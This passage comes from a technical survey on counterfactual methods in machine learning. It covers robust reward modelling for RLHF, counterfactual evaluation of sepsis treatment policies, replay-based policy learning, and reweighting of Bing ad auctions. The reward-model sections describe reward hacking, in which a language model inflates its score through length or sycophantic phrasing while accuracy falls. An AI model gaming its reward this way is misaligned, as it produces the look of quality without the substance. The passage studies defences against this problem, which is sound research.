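| Text causes label | Long 50%, short 50% | Long 67%, short 100% |

Both classifiers are what we want. The first classifier's predictions are independent of genre only when we hold the label fixed. The second's are independent of length overall, but not among the answers marked as helpful, because those include bad long answers. Enforcing the wrong kind of independence in either case would penalise the classifier we want.

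Even the right kind of independence is necessary but not sufficient for counterfactual invariance. Making answers longer could raise a model's scores for half of them and lower its scores for the other half. The distribution of scores might then be the same for long and short answers, even though length affects every score.

### When a reward model prefers length

Developers often train language models with human preferences. People compare two answers to the same question, and a *reward model* learns to score answers so that the preferred one gets the higher score. In the usual Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer answer 1 is

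σ(r₁ − r₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))),

where r₁ and r₂ are the scores. A lead of one point corresponds to a probability of 73%. The developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

A reward model can show the same causal confusion as the driving policy that braked when the brake light was on. Suppose people prefer accurate answers, and the accurate answer is the longer one in 80% of pairs. A reward model that scores answers only by length will pick the preferred answer in 80% of new pairs of the same kind. But a language model trained to maximize that score can raise it by adding words, and length then stops predicting accuracy. This is a form of *reward hacking*, in which the score rises without the improvement it should measure.

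Accuracy on held-out pairs can be a poor guide to this danger. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on mathematics problems with several reward models. A standard reward model picked the better solution in 67.9% of test pairs, compared with 66.1% for InfoRM, an earlier method that filters out information irrelevant to preferences. The language model solved 66.9% of the problems before this training, 67.8% after training with the standard reward model and 48.0% after training with InfoRM. During training with InfoRM, the language model's reward score and its accuracy diverged widely.

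Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, apply counterfactual invariance to this problem. They sort answers into groups by length, or by another unwanted attribute, and minimise

preference loss + λ · Σ (difference between the score distributions of two groups),

where the sum runs over all pairs of groups. They measure the difference by the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two distributions are the same. A second version compares preferred answers only with preferred ones and rejected answers only with rejected ones. These two versions correspond to the two kinds of independence in the table above.

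In one of their tests, the preferred answer began with "Yes, you are right." with 80% probability, and otherwise the rejected answer did. They report that the penalty reduced the resulting bias towards agreement, as well as biases related to length, concepts and demographic groups. But someone has to name each unwanted attribute in advance. The first version of the penalty also assumes that the attribute is unrelated to quality. If 60% of long answers and 40% of short ones were good, a perfect reward model would give the two groups different score distributions, and the penalty would make the model worse.

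### Crome: naming what should matter

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, reverse the task. Their method, Crome, requires a list of the attributes that *should* affect the score and no list of those that shouldn't:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, names five attributes that determine the quality of an answer, such as accuracy and completeness.
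2. It rewrites rejected answers to improve one attribute at a time, and preferred answers to make one attribute worse. Each rewrite forms a training pair with the answer it came from.
3. The method also takes pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, attaches an unrelated question and labels them as ties.
4. A reward model trained on the original data scores the new pairs. Only those on which its prediction is clearly off remain, which leaves about 3.5 times as many training pairs as before.
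5. The final reward model trains on everything. If Δ is the difference between the two scores, the loss is −log σ(Δ) when the first answer is better and −½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)] for a tie. The loss for a tie is lowest when the scores are equal.

One question in the data asks for a table with two potential causes of global warming. The preferred answer explains that greenhouse gases trap heat. The rejected answer says where the gases come from but not how they warm the planet. Edits to these answers might produce the following pairs:

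| Question | First answer | Second answer | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes of global warming | The preferred answer | The same, except that the gases warm the planet by thinning the ozone layer | First is better (accuracy) |
| Causes of global warming | The rejected answer, with a sentence explaining that the gases trap heat | The rejected answer | First is better (completeness) |
| How to mend a bicycle tyre | The rejected answer, with the added sentence | The rejected answer | Tie |

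Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with a standard reward model and with RRM, an earlier method that adds answers taken from other questions but doesn't rewrite them. They used about 60,000 original pairs from a dataset called UltraFeedback. RewardBench tests whether a reward model ranks answers correctly in conversation, safety and reasoning. reWordBench repeats its questions with changes that shouldn't matter, such as paraphrases or extra quotation marks. These are accuracies (%) for reward models built on Gemma-2-9B that read both answers together:

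| Test | Standard | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, held-out pairs | 74.6 | 75.2 | 74.0 |
| RewardBench, average | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
| RewardBench, safety | 77.5 | 74.7 | 87.1 |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 85.9 | 87.3 | 94.4 |
| reWordBench | 60.0 | 64.7 | 72.7 |

Crome was slightly less accurate on data like its training data and much more accurate on other data, as one would expect if it relied less on shortcuts. Across three base models and two types of reward model, its average RewardBench score was 1.1 to 5.5 points higher than RRM's.

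Some of the gain probably comes from information from Gemini about what makes a good answer, which neither baseline could use. When a smaller model, Gemma-3-27B, did the editing, Crome's lead over RRM fell from 5.3 to 2.6 points on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench. The researchers take the remaining lead as evidence that the causal design matters. A baseline trained on the same amount of information from Gemini, but without the causal structure, would test this better.

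They also used the reward models to choose the best of several answers to harmful requests. With two candidates, the chosen answer was harmful in 32.2% of cases with Crome and 32.8% with the standard model. With 32 candidates, the figures were 39.4% and 42.1%. Choosing from more candidates led to more harmful answers with every reward model, though the increase was smaller with Crome.

### Is an edited answer a counterfactual?

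A language model's minimal rewrite of an answer is not strictly a counterfactual. In the three-step procedure for the student Joe, the first step inferred everything particular to him, and the last step kept it fixed. The corresponding counterfactual here is the answer the same writer would have given in the same circumstances if only its accuracy had been different. A language model asked for a minimal rewrite can't recover those circumstances. Srivastava and colleagues call the exact counterfactual intractable and describe their edits as approximations.

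The main practical difficulty is that several attributes change together. In the second pair above, the added sentence makes the answer both more complete and longer. Suppose the reward is a·(quality) + b·(length), and the edit raises each by one unit. Training on the preference label favors a large value of a + b, but the label doesn't determine which of the two coefficients should increase.

The tied pair supplies the missing information because its answers differ in length but not in quality, since neither helps anyone mend a tyre. The score difference is then b, and the loss for a tie is lowest at b = 0, so the reward model has to fit the preferred pairs using a. This works without knowing that length was the problem, because the same reasoning applies to any attribute that changed along with quality.

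But this works only if the reward model treats length in the same way for every question. Suppose it learns to check relevance first:

reward = relevance × [a·(quality) + b·(length)].

For an unrelated question, relevance is zero, so all the ties hold for any value of b. For relevant answers, the preference for length remains unchanged. This is compatible with the stated aim of the ties, which is to teach the model to reward bullet points only if the content is relevant.

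Another variant makes ties by rewriting the worse answer to match the better one in quality, while keeping its own style and the same question. This variant did best on reWordBench, while ties made with unrelated questions did best on RewardBench. All the variants with ties produced more robust reward models than training on the quality edits alone. However, the rewrites often failed to match the better answer's quality exactly, and labelling such a pair as a tie teaches the reward model to ignore a real difference.

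Their theorem shows that the error in the learned reward grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant attributes, but it assumes that edits are perfect and that changing a quality attribute never changes an irrelevant one. The global warming example violates the second assumption, which is why the method needs ties.

The list of attributes is another weak point. For the global warming question, it includes format and conciseness, with weights of 0.15 and 0.1. The edits could therefore train the reward model to score answers on formatting, which researchers often say it should ignore. The preferred answer also claims that cleared land reflects less sunlight than forest, when it usually reflects more. An editor that misses this error will treat the sentence as part of a good answer. Crome can make a reward model follow the editor's judgments of quality more consistently, but it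 can't correct those judgments.

### Separating attributes inside the network

Two methods from 2026 work on the model's internal representation and need no rewritten preference pairs. One of them, CausalRM, by Yang and colleagues, splits the network's summary of an answer into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part. Only the causal part determines the reward, and a penalty limits how much information that part can hold. A second predictor is trained to predict people's preferences from the non-causal part, while the network is trained to make those predictions fail. The two parts together must still reconstruct the original summary.

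This objective only separates features that predict preferences from features that don't, so the names "causal" and "non-causal" are too strong. If length predicts preferences in the training data, the second predictor could use it, so the objective encourages the network to move length out of the non-causal part. A single dataset without edits or separate environments can't show which of the predictive features are causes.

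CausalRM nevertheless did well in a direct test. The researchers put "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in training, then before 30% of both in the test. Compared with training on clean data, accuracy fell by 11.4 points for the standard reward model, 4.0 for InfoRM and 1.7 for CausalRM. Like CausalRM, InfoRM limits the information the reward can use, so this limit may explain much of the robustness. In the mathematics experiment, the language model trained with CausalRM solved 74.0% of the problems, compared with 72.5% for the best alternative.

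Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, instead measure how well an answer reflects its question. They train a decoder to reconstruct a numerical summary of the question from the answer, using four answers to each of 20,000 questions so that differences in style average out. If s is the reconstruction error, their training objective leads to a reward of approximately

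ordinary reward − k·s,

where k sets the strength of the correction. The error was lower for the original answer than for a longer or more flattering rewrite in 87.7% of cases. It was no better than chance at telling preferred answers from rejected ones, so it can only supplement human preferences.

With Gemma-2-9B, this correction raised accuracy on RewardBench from 83.2% to 86.8%, compared with 85.9% for RRM. In a test with longer and shorter versions of the same answers, where 50% means no preference for either length, the standard model scored 24.6% and the corrected model scored 48.0%. However, when Lu and colleagues used the reward models to choose the best of eight answers, the win rate against GPT-4 stayed at 41.0%, and the length-adjusted win rate rose by only 1.6 points.

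This method averaged 85.4% across the four parts of RewardBench, weighted equally, and the comparable version of Crome averaged 85.5%. These figures don't show which method is better, because the two studies used different training data and their standard models scored 83.1% and 79.1%, respectively.

The two methods differ more clearly on safety, where Crome gained most and the correction by Lu and colleagues reduced accuracy from 89.7% to 88.2%. A good reply to a dangerous request is often a refusal, which contains little information about the request and so has a high reconstruction error. Lu and colleagues therefore switch the correction off for the most extreme training pairs, about 7% of the total.

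## Sepsis treatment: judging a new policy from old records

Hospital records allow a closer approximation to a strict counterfactual than edited answers do. With a model of how patients respond to treatment, an analyst can infer the chance factors that affected each patient's outcome, then replay the case with those factors fixed and only the treatment changed. Researchers use these replays to examine treatment policies that no patient has yet received, and to train policies from less data. But even if they knew every probability in the model, they could not be sure what outcome a particular replay should have.

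### Estimating the value of an untried policy

Doctors treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, make a series of decisions about antibiotics, ventilation, and drugs that raise blood pressure. Suppose a program has learned a new policy for these decisions. Trying it on patients could be dangerous, and the records show only what happened under the doctors' policy. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates the expected total reward of one policy from data gathered under another.

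One approach gives more weight to recorded patients whose treatment resembles what the new policy would have chosen, as the next section explains. Another fits a model of how patients' conditions change and uses it to simulate patients treated under the new policy. Both estimate the average outcome under the new policy, but neither shows which of the recorded patients would have fared differently.

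*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) proposes replaying each recorded patient's course under the new policy. A replay uses the patient's eventual outcome, unlike a prediction of risk under a treatment plan. If the model is correct, the expected reward is the same for replays as for newly simulated patients, so replaying doesn't correct the average. Replaying is useful because it breaks the difference in expected reward between two policies into differences for individual patients, which a doctor can check against their charts.

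### Fixing a patient's luck

Oberst and Sontag describe a patient's condition by a limited number of states. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the treatment, which makes this a *Markov decision process*. Their Gumbel-max model turns these probabilities into a structural equation:

next state = the j with the highest score log p_j + g_j.

Here p_j is the probability of state j, and g_j is random noise from the Gumbel distribution. A computer can generate this noise as −log(−log u), where u is a random number between 0 and 1. The rule selects each state j with probability exactly p_j.

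To replay one step, the analyst draws many sets of noise and keeps those that produce the recorded outcome under the recorded treatment. The analyst then reuses the same noise with the new treatment's probabilities and again finds the outcome with the highest score.

Suppose a patient died under a treatment that gives a 20% chance of recovery, a 40% chance of staying ill and a 40% chance of death. The new treatment changes these to 70%, 10% and 20%. One set of noise consistent with the death is:

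| Outcome | Noise | Probability, old treatment | Score | Probability, new treatment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers | 0.5 | 0.2 | −1.11 | 0.7 | 0.14 |
| Stays ill | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.72 | 0.1 | −2.10 |
| Dies | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.2 | −0.61 |

With this noise, the patient would have recovered. If the noise for death had been 2.0, death's score under the new treatment would have been 0.39, and the patient would still have died. Over all the noise consistent with the observed death, the patient recovers in 55% of replays, compared with 70% for a newly simulated patient. The rate is lower in replays because the death is evidence of unfavorable noise, which the new treatment doesn't always overcome.

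The patient never stays ill in these replays. The new treatment halves the probability of death but cuts the probability of staying ill to a quarter, so the score for staying ill falls further and can't overtake the score for death. Oberst and Sontag call this property *counterfactual stability*. If the recorded outcome was i, a replay can end in j only if

p′_j / p_j > p′_i / p_i,

where p′ are the probabilities under the new treatment. With only two outcomes, stability implies the older assumption of *monotonicity*, which says that a treatment that raises the survival rate never kills anyone who would otherwise have survived.

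### A policy that looked better than the doctors'

Oberst and Sontag tested the method on a simple sepsis simulator with four vital signs: heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose. A patient dies if at least three are abnormal at once, and goes home when all four are normal and treatment has stopped. Death counts as −1 and discharge as +1. One patient in five has diabetes, which makes glucose fluctuate more.

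The simulated doctors followed the best possible policy, except for a random action 5% of the time. Oberst and Sontag recorded 1,000 of their patients and hid glucose and diabetes from the records. They fitted a model to what remained and computed the policy that was best according to that model. They also repeated the whole procedure with nothing hidden. The average rewards over 100 repetitions were:

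| Policy and how its reward was obtained | Glucose and diabetes hidden | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' policy, recorded | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| New policy, from reweighted records | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| New policy, from the fitted model | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| New policy, true reward in the simulator | −0.27 | −0.19 |

The new policy is much worse than the doctors', but it scores well above theirs in both estimates. The average from replays is similarly optimistic, as expected, because replays rely on the same faulty model.

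The missing variables explain only part of the error. With no variables hidden, the fitted model still overestimated the reward by 0.77, compared with 1.08 when some were hidden. That model has 1,440 states instead of 144, so 1,000 patients provide few examples of each. Choosing the policy that looks best in a model also favours treatments whose success the model overestimates by chance.

The replays were more useful for finding out what had gone wrong. Oberst and Sontag replayed each patient five times and compared the most common result with the recorded one. About 10% of the patients had died in the records but went home in the replays. They examined one of these patients, whose glucose was dangerously low at several points. A doctor with the full chart would see the danger immediately, but the new policy would have stopped treatment, and all five replays ended in discharge. Glucose problems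 are rare and the model had no information about them, so it had learned that patients usually go home if treatment stops when the other three signs are normal.

The replays were useful here because an expert could recognise what was wrong with them. Doctors can do this only if the chart contains what the model lacks, so they could not spot the effect of a variable that nobody had measured. The experiment was an illustration that used simulated patients and involved no doctors. It also changed only the policy. The new patients responded to treatment as the recorded ones had, so the experiment did not test how the method would work in a hospital whose patients respond differently.

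### Two models that agree on every experiment

The Gumbel-max model is one of many structural models that produce the same probabilities. Such models can disagree about counterfactuals, as with the pill in the first section that either did nothing or helped half of patients and harmed the other half. Two binary variables are enough to write those two cases as structural models. Let T be 0 for the old treatment and 1 for the new one, let Y be 1 if the patient survives, and let U be a fair coin toss, 0 or 1, that is independent of the treatment. Consider two models:

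- **Model A:** Y = U.
- **Model B:** Y = U under the old treatment, and Y = 1 − U under the new one.

Both models predict that half the patients survive under each treatment, so we can't use trials or passive records to tell the models apart. But they differ on what would have happened to a patient who died under the old treatment. This patient must have U = 0, so model A predicts death under the new treatment and model B predicts survival.

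The disagreement is usually less extreme. Suppose 50% of patients survive under the old treatment and 80% under the new one, and let q be the share who would survive under both. These survival rates are consistent with any q from 30% to 50%. Among the half who died under the old treatment, the share the new one would have saved is (80% − q) / 50%, which lies between 60% and 100%. Monotonicity sets q to 50%, so the share is 60%. All these models give the same 80% survival rate under the new treatment, so the ambiguity affects statements about particular patients but not the average.

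Stability is an assumption about which of these models is plausible. Oberst and Sontag motivate it with an example of four outcomes and two models that produce identical probabilities. Under one model, outcome 3 would certainly have happened, and under the other, outcome 4 would have. Stability rules out the first model because the change of treatment makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves the observed outcome as likely as before. The assumption seems reasonable, but as they acknowledge, no data can test it.

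### Reporting a range

An analyst can report the lowest and highest counterfactual probability across all the models that fit, instead of choosing one model. Computing this range directly is impractical for large problems, because the number of possible noise values grows exponentially with the number of states and treatments. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) derives formulas that give the range without a search.

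For the patient with three possible outcomes, the probabilities alone allow a chance of recovery from 25% to 100%. Ranges this wide are of little use over many steps, so Lally and colleagues assume stability and add a second assumption, also called monotonicity. Under this second assumption, observing an outcome can't make it less likely in the counterfactual case, and a possible outcome that didn't occur can't become more likely. Their formulas then narrow the range to between 50% and 70%, which includes the Gumbel-max answer of 55%.

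These formulas require the exact transition probabilities, which a hospital has to estimate from limited records. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) extends the method to cover this uncertainty too. It computes a confidence interval for every transition probability and finds the widest counterfactual range those intervals allow. In the two-outcome example, if survival under the new treatment could be anything from 75% to 85%, the lower bound on the share of deaths it would have prevented falls from 60% to 50%.

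As a check, they evaluated a policy in GridWorld, a simple game in which an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal. The policy's true value was 333. With exact probabilities, the average lower and upper bounds were 249 and 387. Estimating the probabilities from 10,000 simulated episodes gave average bounds of 183 and 398, and using a million episodes gave 241 and 389. Most of the remaining gap between the bounds comes from uncertainty about the causal model, which more data can't reduce.

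Lally and colleagues also use the ranges to find the smallest number of actions that would have had to change in a failed episode to raise the expected reward above a chosen level, even in the worst case the ranges allow. In one GridWorld episode that ended in a fire, changing one action avoided the fire in most replays, but none reached the goal. With two changes, over 60% of replays reached the goal.

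They compared the resulting policies with ones that assume the Gumbel-max model, also allowing for estimation error. The scores are average worst-case rewards across the causal models that satisfy their assumptions:

| Task | Ranges from exact probabilities | Ranges from estimated probabilities | Gumbel-max |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridWorld, first version | 283 | 283 | 227 |
| GridWorld, second version | −21.1 | −21.9 | −56.6 |
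| Frozen Lake | 34.7 | 34.6 | −4.8 |
| Aircraft navigation | −11.1 | −24.6 | −78.3 |

This test favours the ranges because that method maximises worst-case reward. But it shows that a policy chosen with one causal model can do much worse if another is true. The Gumbel-max model also often underestimated how many actions had to change. It took 293 seconds on the aircraft task, compared with 10 for the ranges, and was too slow to run on the sepsis task.

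Lally and colleagues use "robust" to refer to uncertainty about a fixed environment. The training data and the tests come from the same decision process, and the method assumes that the recorded state is complete. They leave hidden confounders to future work. Their ranges would not have protected Oberst and Sontag's evaluator, because a model that omits glucose can have narrow confidence intervals around the wrong probabilities.

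### Correcting a simulator with real episodes

Replays can also help to choose a policy. Bareinboim and colleagues call this off-policy learning when the data come from a different policy. Engineers often train policies in a simulator because real experience is hard to collect, but a policy trained this way can end up fitted to the simulator's errors. In *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*, Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018) replace invented situations with ones inferred from real episodes.

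The test uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes three boxes onto three targets and can't pull them. At each step, every square of the board has a 90% chance of appearing empty, whatever it contains. The simulator has the exact rules of movement but has to learn what starting boards look like. Every real board is solvable, but the learned generator often produced unsolvable ones. For example, if a policy solves 90% of solvable boards and 40% of the generated boards can't be solved, its simulated success rate would be 54%.

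Buesing and colleagues' method, counterfactually guided policy search, works as follows:

1. Record a real episode under some policy.
2. Infer the starting board from everything observed during the episode.
3. Simulate ten new attempts on that board, with different actions.
4. Adjust the policy towards the attempts that earned the most reward, and repeat.

They first used the inferred boards only to evaluate policies, working from records of a player that moved at random. The error in the estimated value of three policies fell as they used more of each 50-step episode to infer the board, and complete episodes gave accurate estimates. Reweighting the same records failed, with relative errors above 0.8, because random play was too different from the policies under evaluation. In training, the method did better than a simulator with invented boards and one that inferred the board from the first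 observation only. It also did better than a standard method that learned directly from the same amount of real play, but that method did not have the rules of the game.

This experiment comes closest in this section to testing robustness to a distribution shift, because the invented boards differ from those the policy will face. The replays remove most of that difference by using real data. The real game, however, never changed. Counterfactual ambiguity causes little trouble here because Sokoban's moves have no random element, so once the analyst knows the board, only one outcome is possible. The researchers also inferred the boards unusually well because they trained the inference model with access to the true boards. Buesing and colleagues warn that with poor inference, an analyst could attribute a failure to the player when the environment caused it, and so overestimate how well other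 actions would have worked.

### Subtracting luck during training

Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back*, use replays for a different purpose, which is to make learning less noisy. Many reinforcement-learning methods adjust a policy in proportion to

(return − baseline) × ∇ log π(action | state),

where the return is the total reward that follows the action and π is the probability the policy gave it. The policy then favours actions that did better than the baseline. One common method, RLOO, tries several continuations from the same state and compares each return with the average of the others. Look Back does the same with one real continuation and several counterfactual ones that share its luck.

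Suppose one action is worth one point more than another, and luck adds to every return a random amount with a standard deviation of 10. The difference between two independent attempts then has a standard deviation of about 14, which hides the one-point advantage. If both attempts have the same luck, the difference is exactly one point.

Kim and colleagues prove that Look Back gives the correct adjustment on average, so that it is *unbiased*, under these conditions:

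- The noise terms in the structural model are independent of one another, and their distributions don't depend on the policy.
- The counterfactual distributions are exact for that model.
- Each counterfactual continuation draws its actions from the current policy with fresh randomness.
- There are at least two continuations, and some standard mathematical conditions hold.

Any structural model of this form that reproduces the transition probabilities works, even if it isn't the true one, because only the average has to be right. But the choice of model affects the noise. In models A and B above, the difference in Y between the two treatments averages zero. With shared luck, the difference is always 0 in model A but always 1 or −1 in model B, so its variance is 0 in A and 1 in B, compared with 0.5 for independent attempts. The wrong choice can therefore make learning noisier. With groups of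 four, the theorem guarantees less noise than RLOO if the part of luck that affects all actions equally has a standard deviation at least 3.8 times that of the part that affects them differently. If the counterfactuals come from a learned model, the bias is at most proportional to that model's error.

In the first experiment, an agent sees a number and has to choose the same number, but random noise disturbs the reward. As the noise increased, RLOO and a basic method without a baseline deteriorated quickly, while Look Back continued to learn. In the second experiment, many agents share one reward, so for each agent, luck is what the others do. With exact counterfactuals, Look Back required so many extra simulations that another method, CCA, did better with the same amount of interaction. With learned counterfactual models, Look Back no longer needed those simulations and beat CCA.

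For these two experiments, Kim and colleagues trained the counterfactual models on pairs of outcomes with the same noise, which real environments rarely provide. The third experiment did without such pairs. It used Chrome's dinosaur game, in which the player jumps over cacti and avoids birds. The researchers trained an image-generating model to predict the next frame, ran it backwards to recover the noise behind a real frame, and then generated the frame again with a different action. Over 15 training runs, the results were:

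| Method | Collisions per obstacle (%) | Average survival time |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO, true simulator | 7.31 ± 14.21 | 103.6 ± 29.0 |
| Look Back, true simulator | 3.29 ± 0.36 | 113.9 ± 7.9 |
| RLOO, learned model | 7.89 ± 14.10 | 97.5 ± 28.2 |
| Look Back, learned model | 3.77 ± 1.15 | 109.0 ± 18.9 |

Look Back may do better mainly because it fails less often. If the ± figures are standard deviations, one run that hit 58% of obstacles and fourteen that hit about 3.7% would produce RLOO's first result. The game also suits the method, because the obstacles appear at random whatever the player does.

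All three experiments test how efficiently a policy learns. Kim and colleagues trained and tested each policy under the same conditions, so the results don't show whether it would still work if, for example, obstacles moved faster than they did in training.

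## Search advertising and video streaming: counterfactual predictions checked by live experiments

Forecasts about average outcomes are easier to check than forecasts about individuals, since nobody can observe how a particular sepsis patient would have fared under another treatment. Checking is especially easy for an online service, which can run a new policy on part of its traffic and compare the result with the forecast. Researchers have done this for advertisements on Microsoft's Bing search engine and for Puffer, a public platform for testing video streaming. The forecasts were close to the results in both cases, but they relied on random choices that the services were already making when they recorded the data.

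### Why the logs mislead

Bing runs an auction whenever someone searches. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) explain in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* that the system scores each ad by multiplying the advertiser's bid by the estimated probability of a click. Ads whose scores exceed a minimum, called the *reserve*, can appear above the search results. Others can appear only in the sidebar, where fewer people notice them.

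The researchers wanted to know whether a popular ad at the top affects clicks on the ad below it. They compared two groups of 2,000 pages, and these are the shares of pages on which users clicked the second ad:

| Estimated click probability of the top ad | All pages | Pages where the second ad has a low estimate | Pages where the second ad has a high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 6.2% | 5.1% | 18.1% |
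| 15% or more | 7.5% | 4.8% | 15.6% |

A popular top ad seems to help the second ad across all pages, but it seems to hurt the second ad once the pages are split by whether that ad's estimate is high or low. The likely reason is that people who want to buy something click more on every ad, and their searches also bring up ads with higher estimates. The split removes some of this confounding, but other differences between users may remain, and accounting for them could reverse the conclusion again.

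Engineers can rerun an old ad auction with a different reserve price to learn which ads would have appeared, but not whether the user would have clicked on them. This problem doesn't arise when they test a new image classifier on old pictures, because the correct labels don't depend on the classifier's answers.

### Reweighting the pages

Bottou and colleagues varied the settings slightly at random and recorded each choice. They multiplied the reserves on each page by a random number that averaged 1 and was between 0.52 and 1.74 on 95% of pages. Nothing about the user influences this number, so any systematic relation between it and clicks must be an effect of the reserves.

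To estimate the average number of clicks under a different distribution of reserves, they give each recorded page a weight:

Y\* ≈ (1/n) · Σ y_i · w_i, where w_i = P\*(setting on page i) / P(setting on page i).

Here y_i is the number of clicks on page i, P is the probability of the setting when the page was recorded, and P\* is its probability under the new policy. The probabilities of everything else, such as what people search for and how they respond to the ads they see, are the same under both policies and cancel out, so the analyst doesn't need a model of users. This is a form of off-policy evaluation, the task from the previous section.

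For example, suppose the system chose a low, medium or high reserve with probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20%, and we want to know what would have happened with 60%, 30% and 10%. Five recorded pages might look like this:

| Page | Reserve | Old probability | New probability | Weight | Clicks | Weight × clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | 20% | 60% | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | Medium | 60% | 30% | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
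| 3 | Medium | 60% | 30% | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | Medium | 60% | 30% | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | High | 20% | 10% | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The recorded average is 2/5 = 0.4 clicks per page, and the estimate for the new policy is 3.5/5 = 0.7. Most of this estimate comes from the click on page 1. Without that click, the estimate would have been 0.1.

### Too little data or too little exploration

The largest weights belong to settings that the old system rarely chose and the new one would choose often. A few pages with such settings can dominate the estimate, so Bottou and colleagues give zero weight to any page whose weight exceeds a set limit. They also calculate how much the discarded pages could change the estimate.

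Suppose the limit in the example is 2. Page 1 no longer counts, and the estimate falls to 0.1. The remaining weights average 0.4, so the discarded setting would apply to about 60% of pages under the new policy. If no page can receive more than one click, those pages add between 0 and 0.6 to the average, and the true value is between 0.1 and 0.7, apart from sampling error.

Bottou and colleagues call the range from 0.1 to 0.7 the *inner* confidence interval. It reflects too little exploration, so recording more pages in the same way would not narrow it. But if the system chose the low reserve 40% of the time, that setting's weight would be 1.5, and those pages would count toward the estimate. The *outer* interval reflects the sampling error from having only five pages, and it shrinks as the number of pages grows. Engineers can therefore use the two intervals to decide whether to keep collecting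 data or change the experiment.

Knowing how the system works can reduce the need for exploration. Users see the ads but not the reserve, so two reserves that produce the same page must lead to the same clicks. Suppose page 1 would have shown the same ads with a medium reserve, but not with a high one. Its weight then becomes the ratio of the probabilities of showing *those ads*, (60% + 30%) / (20% + 60%) = 1.125, instead of 3. In the Bing data, this change made estimates accurate over a much wider range of reserves.

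### The check on Bing

Bottou and colleagues recorded 22 million pages with random reserves over five weeks. They used these pages to estimate how the number of ads above the results, the number of clicks and the revenue would change with higher or lower reserves. During the same weeks, a second, equally large group of pages ran with reserves about 18% lower. All three quantities measured on this second group closely matched the estimates.

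An 18% reduction was well within the range of the random variation, and the inner intervals widened sharply outside that range. Compared with the unmodified system, the random variation slightly increased the number of ads above the results and made no significant difference to clicks or revenue.

The same records can be used to answer many other questions, such as what would happen if the reserve varied by kind of search. Automated optimisation may pick a poorly explored setting, so Bottou and colleagues recommend maximising the lower end of the interval instead of the estimate.

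### Why replaying a network recording is biased

Reweighting works well when each decision affects one page. A video streaming session involves a long series of decisions, and its weight is the product of the weights for each one. If a new algorithm were only 10% more likely than the old one to make each of 100 recorded choices, the session's weight would be about 14,000. Engineers therefore usually test streaming algorithms in a simulator.

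A streaming service divides a video into short chunks, and an algorithm chooses the picture quality of each one. Higher quality means a larger download. If the player's buffer of downloaded video runs out, the video stalls. The usual simulator replays the throughput (download speed) from a recorded session and calculates how full the buffer would have been with another algorithm's choices. But throughput depends partly on the chosen quality, because a connection takes time to reach full speed.

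Suppose a link can carry 8 megabits per second, and every download starts with a half-second delay. A 2-megabit chunk takes 0.75 seconds, so the recorded throughput is 2.7 megabits per second. An 8-megabit chunk would take 1.5 seconds, but a simulator that replays the recorded throughput predicts 3 seconds and could therefore predict stalls that would never happen.

Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues (2022), in *CausalSim*, address this with two equations:

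throughput = F(choice, hidden condition)

next state = G(current state, throughput, choice).

The hidden condition stands for things like link capacity and competing traffic. The method assumes that the algorithm's choices affect throughput but not this condition. If we could infer the condition from a recording, we could keep it fixed and change the choices, as with the student Joe in the first section.

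### What random assignment adds

Puffer assigns an algorithm to each session at random, so every algorithm faces the same distribution of network conditions. The experiment guarantees this invariance, whereas invariant risk minimisation has to assume that some relation is the same in every environment.

In the simplest case, throughput is the product of one number for the quality chosen and another for the network condition. Suppose one algorithm always picks low quality and averages 3 megabits per second, while another always picks high quality and averages 6. Both algorithms face the same conditions on average, so high quality must double the throughput. A session that recorded 4 megabits per second at low quality would have had 8 at high quality.

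This last step depends on the product form, which requires the ratio to be the same in every session. Random assignment alone would not justify it, because models that match on every average can differ on a particular session, as in the sepsis case. The product form is a rank-1 example of *low-rank structure*, in which a few numbers for each choice and each condition determine the whole table of possible throughputs.

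Real connections can be more complicated. In the example with the half-second delay, the larger chunk doubles the throughput on a link of 8 megabits per second but raises it by only a third on a link of 2. One ratio can't describe both links. For a structure of rank r, Alomar and colleagues prove that the whole table can be recovered if:

- each step provides at least r measurements;
- the measurements determine the hidden condition once the choice is known;
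- there are at least r algorithms for every possible choice, and their behaviour differs enough.

With five levels of quality and rank 2, the theorem requires ten algorithms. Puffer was testing only five, and it offered many different chunk sizes. The practical method therefore gives up the theorem's guarantee and trains three neural networks:

1. The first estimates the hidden condition from the choice and the throughput.
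2. The second tries to identify the algorithm from that estimate.
3. The third predicts the next state from the current state, the choice and the estimated condition.

The first network learns to make the third network's predictions accurate while keeping the second network from guessing correctly. If the second network guesses no better than chance, the estimated conditions look the same for every algorithm, as they should after random assignment.

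### Tests on Puffer

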